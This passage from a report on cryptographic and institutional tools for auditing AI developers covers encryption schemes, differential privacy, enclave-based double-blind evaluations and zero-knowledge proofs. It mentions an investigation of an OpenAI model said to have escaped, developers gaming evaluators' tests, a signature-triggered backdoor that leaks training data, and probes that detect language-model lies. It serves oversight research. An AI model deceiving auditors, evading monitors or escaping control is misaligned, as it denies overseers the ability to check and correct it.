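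Encryption has no effect at this stage, because the investigators have already read the transcripts. An independent key issuer might have strengthened their position a little, because OpenAI could not have cut off their access during a dispute over wording. OpenAI could still have enforced the redaction clause.

Wijk and colleagues call the investigation "an excellent precedent" and praise OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way. They also admit to a conflict, because they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

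Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with inviting respected outsiders, but complain that the company whose model had escaped chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, like the one that investigates US plane crashes. Cotra agrees that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering. A body with such powers could insist on an independent key issuer, which OpenAI had no obligation to accept in July.

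*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) compares investigations of this kind to open-ended science, in which researchers form hypotheses and look for creative ways to test them. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge both the findings and the investigators. Her team published its methods but not its prompts or code.

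Attribute-based encryption (ABE) could help a second team check the evidence that must stay private. The key issuer could give that team a key to exactly the same transcripts so it could repeat the analysis with a different model. A hash published at the time of the first investigation would show that both teams had the same data. OpenAI would still need to agree, or someone would need the power to overrule it.

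On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, to work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. An assessor with employee-level access could search OpenAI's original records, and would need an encrypted copy elsewhere mainly to check that nobody had altered or deleted them.

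## Which methods give answers instead of records?

An ABE key opens whole records. The access policy controls who can read a conversation, but not what the reader calculates from it or does with it afterwards. For example, an auditor might want to know how many users asked a chatbot for help with malware in July 2026. With ABE, the auditor would need a key that opens every conversation from that month. Other methods can give the auditor the number without revealing the conversations.

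### What two counts reveal

Even a count can reveal what is in one person's record. Suppose a store contains the conversations of 1,000 users, and an auditor learns that 213 of them discussed a mental illness. The auditor then asks for the same count without Maria Lopez and gets 212, so Maria must have discussed one. This attack is called differencing. Refusing questions about small groups doesn't prevent it, because the two counts cover 1,000 and 999 users.

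Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn this way by adding random noise to each answer. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible answers,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

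When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so including or leaving out one person hardly changes the chance of any answer. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions and can be zero for a simple count. The noise usually added to a count has an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the noise exceeds 10 in size about 37% of the time and 30 about 5% of the time. The two counts might be 221 and 206, and someone who saw both would learn almost nothing about Maria.

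Noise of this size hardly affects an auditor's comparison of 2,000 malware requests in June with 3,000 in July. But it makes it hard to find out whether the chatbot ever gave anyone working instructions for a nerve agent, because a method that hides whether any one person's conversation is in the store must also hide the one the auditor is looking for. Suppose the chatbot did so once, and the auditor's test raises a false alarm for 5% of stores in which it never happened. With δ = 0, the definition limits the chance of a correct alarm to 5.5% when ε = 0.1 and 13.6% when ε = 1. Better statistics can't raise these limits, because the definition covers every possible set of answers.

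The developer can restrict the noise to questions about people. Exact counts of internal test runs, which involve no users, don't need it.

An auditor could also ask the same question 100 times and average out the noise. To prevent this, the system adds up the ε of every answer and stops answering when the total reaches a fixed budget. The US Census Bureau, which used differential privacy for the 2020 census, could plan its tables in advance, but an investigator whose next question depends on the last answer can't, and may run out of budget halfway through.

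Whoever adds the noise must also do so honestly. A developer that chose the noise itself, instead of drawing it at random, could subtract three from a count of three incidents and report zero. Bell and colleagues build on protocols in which the data holder must prove that it generated the noise correctly.

### Keys that reveal only a result

In functional encryption, each key is made for a function f. Decrypting an encrypted record x with that key reveals f(x) and nothing else. ABE is the special case in which the function returns either the whole record or nothing.

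The practical schemes calculate weighted sums. In a simple one that Abdalla, Bourse, De Caro and Pointcheval published in 2015, the authority has a secret number for each field, s₁ and s₂, and publishes g^(s₁) and g^(s₂). To encrypt the values x₁ and x₂, the data owner picks a random number *r* and stores three elements with the exponents

r, s₁r + x₁ and s₂r + x₂.

The key for the weights y₁ and y₂ is s₁y₁ + s₂y₂. The reader multiplies the last two exponents by their weights, adds the results, and subtracts *r* times the key. The terms containing secrets cancel, leaving x₁y₁ + x₂y₂.

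Suppose a log entry records 4 tool errors and 1 blocked action, and an auditor may learn only a risk score, defined as the number of errors plus twice the number of blocked actions. Working modulo 11 again, let the secrets be 3 and 5, and let *r* be 2. The stored exponents are 2, 3·2 + 4 = 10, and 5·2 + 1 = 11, which reduces to 0. The auditor's key is 3·1 + 5·2 = 13, which reduces to 2. The result is 1·10 + 2·0 − 2·2 = 6, the correct score. In a real system the score is still in an exponent, so the auditor finds it by trying small numbers until one fits, which works for counts and scores but not for text.

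If the auditor later gets a key for the plain sum of the two fields, the result is 5. The difference between 6 and 5 is the number of blocked actions, so the auditor now knows both fields. This is differencing again, and the issuer has to consider all of an auditor's keys together to prevent it. The key also gives a score for every entry. If the auditor should see only a total for the whole log, the developer must encrypt the column as one long list.

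Everyone has to trust the key issuer as much as in ABE, since it could issue a key with weights that reveal a single field. The calculations take about as long as in ABE. Schemes for slightly more complex formulas are also practical, but those that could run any program exist only in theory. FENTEC, a European research project, published software libraries for functional encryption in 2019 and used them to build a service that estimates the risk of heart disease from encrypted patient data. An AI auditor could use something similar for numerical fields, but not to determine whether an agent lied.

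### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a host calculate on ciphertexts and produce an encrypted answer. A scheme that van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan published in 2010 shows the idea with whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, the software picks random numbers *q* and *r* and computes

c = p·q + 2r + m.

To decrypt, the key holder divides *c* by *p*. If the remainder is odd, *m* is 1, and if it is even, *m* is 0.

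Suppose *p* is 101 and a 1 means that a test run ended in a tool error. The owner encrypts the 1s for two runs as 101·7 + 2·3 + 1 = 714 and 101·4 + 2·2 + 1 = 409, which leave remainders of 7 and 5 when divided by 101. The host, which doesn't know *p*, multiplies the ciphertexts and gets 292,026. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so both runs ended in an error. Multiplying ciphertexts gives AND, and adding them gives XOR. These two operations are enough to build any calculation.

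But the remainders grow with each multiplication. If the host multiplies the result by 409 again, the remainder should be 35·5 = 175, but dividing by 101 leaves only 74. Since 74 is even, the key holder gets 0 instead of 1. Craig Gentry found a way around this in 2009. The host runs the decryption procedure on encrypted data and gets a fresh ciphertext with a small remainder. This step is a large part of why the method is slow.

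It is hard to decide who should hold the decryption key in an audit, because the same key decrypts both the answer and the records. If the developer holds it, the developer sees the auditor's answer first and could report a different one. If the auditor holds it, the host must never give the auditor the encrypted records. Several parties could each hold a share of the key, as with the escrow agents discussed earlier, and agree to decrypt only answers. Basic homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove that the host ran the right calculation.

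Apple has used the method since 2024 to let iPhones look up unknown callers. The phone encrypts the number, and a server finds the matching entry without learning who called. The person asking holds the key, and the encryption hides the query rather than the database. An auditor could search a developer's unencrypted corpus this way without revealing the search terms. Counting and searching are feasible at some scale, but using a language model to read transcripts is not.

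### What each side needs to hide

Protecting the developer's records is not enough, because the evaluator has secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. The developer wants to protect its weights, training data and design. The evaluator wants to protect its test questions and scoring methods, but the developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, which is hard to check without watching the test.

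The risk that an AI developer could cheat on an evaluator's tests has been compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect a test automatically, because evaluators usually run their tests on the developer's servers. Some developers promise not to keep the test data, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify this.

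Bucknall and colleagues also point out that checking whether a dataset contains a given item may be enough to find copyright violations. It is probably not enough to find all the harmful content in a corpus, because the searcher doesn't know in advance what to search for. Every encrypted search described earlier has the same limit.

One objection is that secrecy makes audits worse. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the evaluators find more if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but argue that evaluators could get many of the same benefits from deeper access, and that independence may be worth the effort of rediscovering what the developer already knows. This argument is less convincing for investigations of complex logs. In the Hugging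 Face case, the investigators relied on OpenAI's staff to explain how the datasets were put together, which they could not have learned from deeper access alone.

### Programs that neither side can watch

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can keep both sides' information secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, so the cloud provider can't read it.

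The parties also need to know which program is running. They find out through remote attestation:

1. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software, from the firmware to the application.
2. The chip signs the hashes, together with a new public key for the enclave and a random number from the person checking. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
3. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. Ideally, it gets these by building the software from its published source code.
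4. If they match, each party encrypts its data for the enclave and sends it.
5. The enclave runs the program, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

To use an enclave, the parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer and its firmware, which outsiders can't inspect. They also have to trust the manufacturer and the cloud provider not to collude. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from a chip's timing or by tampering with its memory. The party that launches the enclave can also switch it off at any time.

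In an AI evaluation, the developer may also want to keep the code that runs its model secret, but the evaluator can't safely send test questions to hidden code that might leak them. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while a tool checks that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

### The enclave pilots

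Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe OpenMined's 2024 test with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, mentioned earlier, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using fake data, both organisations approved it, and the enclave ran it on the real data. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the data and compute the result.

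Tests with real secrets came two years later, when Google DeepMind announced evaluations of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, tested the model with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, drawn from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

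The protection was weaker than the design was meant to provide. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that not all the code could be inspected or checked against the approved list. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to check its hash, and the evaluators relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. This meant Google vouched for the enclave as well as owning the model and running the cloud. The pilot shows that two organisations will entrust real secrets to this kind of system, but an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would have wanted another company to verify the report.

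Computing overhead is falling. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* could use only ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. Trask and colleagues used a graphics processor with built-in protection and cite an overhead of under 5%, though this figure comes from its maker, NVIDIA, rather than the pilot. They now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

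Commercial services use the same technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model and its instructions. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' secrets.

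These pilots queried a model, but an enclave could also run a program over stored logs. An attribute authority could check the enclave's attestation report and then issue an ABE key to the enclave instead of a person. The enclave could, for example, decrypt July's conversations, use a language model to find the requests for malware, and release only the count. This would overcome ABE's main limitation and still allow questions about what the conversations mean. Somebody would still have to check that the program can't reveal conversations through its answers, and repeated counts would still allow differencing.

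Attestation also can't show that a log is accurate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that attestation can prove which source a program's data came from, but not that the source is correct.

### Proofs without the data

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The commitments described earlier, C = g^x · h^r, make a simple related check possible. Suppose a developer publishes a commitment to its number of incidents each day. The numbers for three days are 2, 0 and 1, and the random numbers that hide them are 5, 7 and 4. Multiplying the three commitments gives

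g^(2+0+1) · h^(5+7+4) = g^3 · h^16,

or g^3 · h^5 modulo 11. The developer reveals only 3 and 5. An auditor can check that they fit the product, and so learns that there were three incidents without learning on which days.

Full zero-knowledge proofs extend this to any calculation. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) lists what a developer could prove with them: that its training data has certain statistical properties, that it trained a model on that data, and that it answered all its customers' queries with that model. Proving that a developer had trained a logistic regression, a very simple model, on 4 gigabytes of data took about 4,000 times as much computing as the training itself.

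More recent work is faster, at least for simple models. Bell and colleagues checked that someone had trained a handwriting classifier with differential privacy. The check took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. Their approach covers only a mathematically convenient class of models, which excludes large language models.

They also show why an auditor can't check such a privacy claim just by querying the model. A dishonest developer could build in a backdoor that outputs the training data whenever a query contains a valid digital signature. Nobody without the signing key can produce such a query, so the model passes every test the auditor could try.

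With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's calculations or a chip maker. But the developer computes the proof, so it has to know the auditor's question. Bucknall and colleagues note that two earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits assume that the model's owner sees the whole audit. The proof also covers only the data the developer put into it. Some cryptocurrencies, such as Zcash, use these proofs every day to show hidden payments are valid, but their use on large AI models is still experimental.

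### Supervised rooms and the OpenAI cases

Courts have so far relied on supervision instead of cryptography. In a case that book authors brought against OpenAI, the parties agreed in September 2024 that the authors' lawyers and experts could inspect training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. The inspectors had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and couldn't bring recording devices. They could take notes but not copy the data into them. This arrangement protects the data from outsiders fairly well, but it doesn't protect the inspectors from the owner.

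The New York Times and the Daily News searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. According to a letter their lawyers filed in November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers couldn't use it to trace their articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. Running an agreed program in an enclave, or keeping a separate copy of the results that OpenAI's engineers couldn't reach, would have made such a dispute less likely.

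The dispute over chat logs was partly about whether answers could replace records. OpenAI offered to search the sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead ordered it to produce the whole de-identified sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. One reason was that conversations without copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. A search for copied text, with or without encryption, would have missed those conversations.

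The publishers claimed that OpenAI could search its data all along when they asked the court on 9 July 2026 to punish the company for withholding datasets and chat logs, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accuse it of deleting conversations. There appears to be no published ruling on this request. The main question, whether training on the articles was fair use, was also undecided on 2 November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

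Remote systems can limit what inspectors see without bringing them into a room. OpenSAFELY, which researchers in England have used since 2020 to study patients' medical records, works like this:

1. Researchers write their code using made-up data.
2. The system runs the code where the real records are stored.
3. Trained staff check the results before releasing them.
4. A public log shows which code ran.

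This method works at full speed on tens of millions of records, and researchers can ask new questions at any time. They have to trust the system's operators, who can see the code and the results. Checkers also hide or round small numbers to protect patients, so a single rare event can disappear from the results, as it can with differential privacy.

An AI developer could offer auditors such a system today, but choosing who runs it raises the same problem as choosing who runs DBMask's proxy. A developer that ran it could also refuse to release an embarrassing result.

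### When records can't replace the model

All the methods for querying stored data also fall short when a question is about the model itself. The experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho, mentioned earlier, show how much this matters. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied each probe's size, the amount of data it had and how much of the audited model it could see.

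| Audit task | Models audited | Result with outputs only | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Quite accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | More queries and larger probes |
| Detect a developer that reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 0.50, the same as guessing | Seeing inside the model |
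| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts | Seeing the hidden layer closest to the output |

The scores in the last two rows give the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. No amount of data or computing helped a probe detect manipulated responses when it saw only the classifier's final yes-or-no answers. The developer in this test always substituted an answer that was plausible on its own, so nothing in the answer showed that it belonged to another input.

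For lies, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers. Using 3,000 transcripts with the hidden layer raised the score to 0.98. More transcripts could make up for the missing layers in only one of the four models, Mistral.

In this study, "data" means queries the auditor sends or transcripts with known lies, not a developer's stored logs, so the scores are only a rough guide to what an archive of logs could replace.

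A developer could partly make up for an auditor's lack of model access by storing the probes' inputs with each logged reply. The probes used an average of each hidden layer over the whole reply, compressed to 256 numbers. At four bytes per number, this would add about a kilobyte per layer to each reply, which the developer could encrypt with the text. The auditor would still need known lies from the same model to train a probe, and couldn't later ask for a layer that nobody had saved. The developer could also falsify the stored numbers. Running the probe and the model together in an enclave would avoid these problems without showing the auditor the weights.

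Deeper access doesn't guarantee reliable results either. When Goyal, Cen and Ho tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even when the probes used all the layers and the most data. More access sometimes made the results worse. An auditor would therefore be unwise to accept a probe's score without reading some of the transcripts behind it, whether the probe runs in an enclave or elsewhere.

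### Comparing the methods

Developers can combine these methods, for example by adding noise to the answers from an enclave. The table shows what each one does alone.

| Method | Hides data from the host? | Hides data from the querier? | Hides the query? | Allows new questions? | Proves completeness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABE with searchable encryption | Yes, apart from leakage | No, the querier reads every record the key opens | Partly, and from the key issuer only with blind key issue | Yes, within the existing labels and keywords | No |
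| Functional encryption | Yes | Yes, except for the result | Not from the key issuer | Yes, with a new key, but only simple formulas | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes, if someone else controls the decryption key | Yes, if the querier encrypts it | Yes, but complex ones are very slow | No |
| Trusted execution environment | Yes, if the chip is secure | Yes, except for the result | Test prompts yes, code only in part | Yes, once both sides approve the program | No, it proves only which program ran |
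| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, since the developer can keep the data | Yes | Not from the developer | Yes, with a new proof each time | Only for data the developer committed to earlier |
| Supervised room | No, whoever runs the machines can read it | No, but it limits copying | No | Yes | No |
| Remote system with checked outputs | No, the operator can read it | Mostly | Not from the operator | Yes, if the operator approves the code | No |
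| Differential privacy | No | It hides each person's contribution | No | Yes, until the budget runs out | No |
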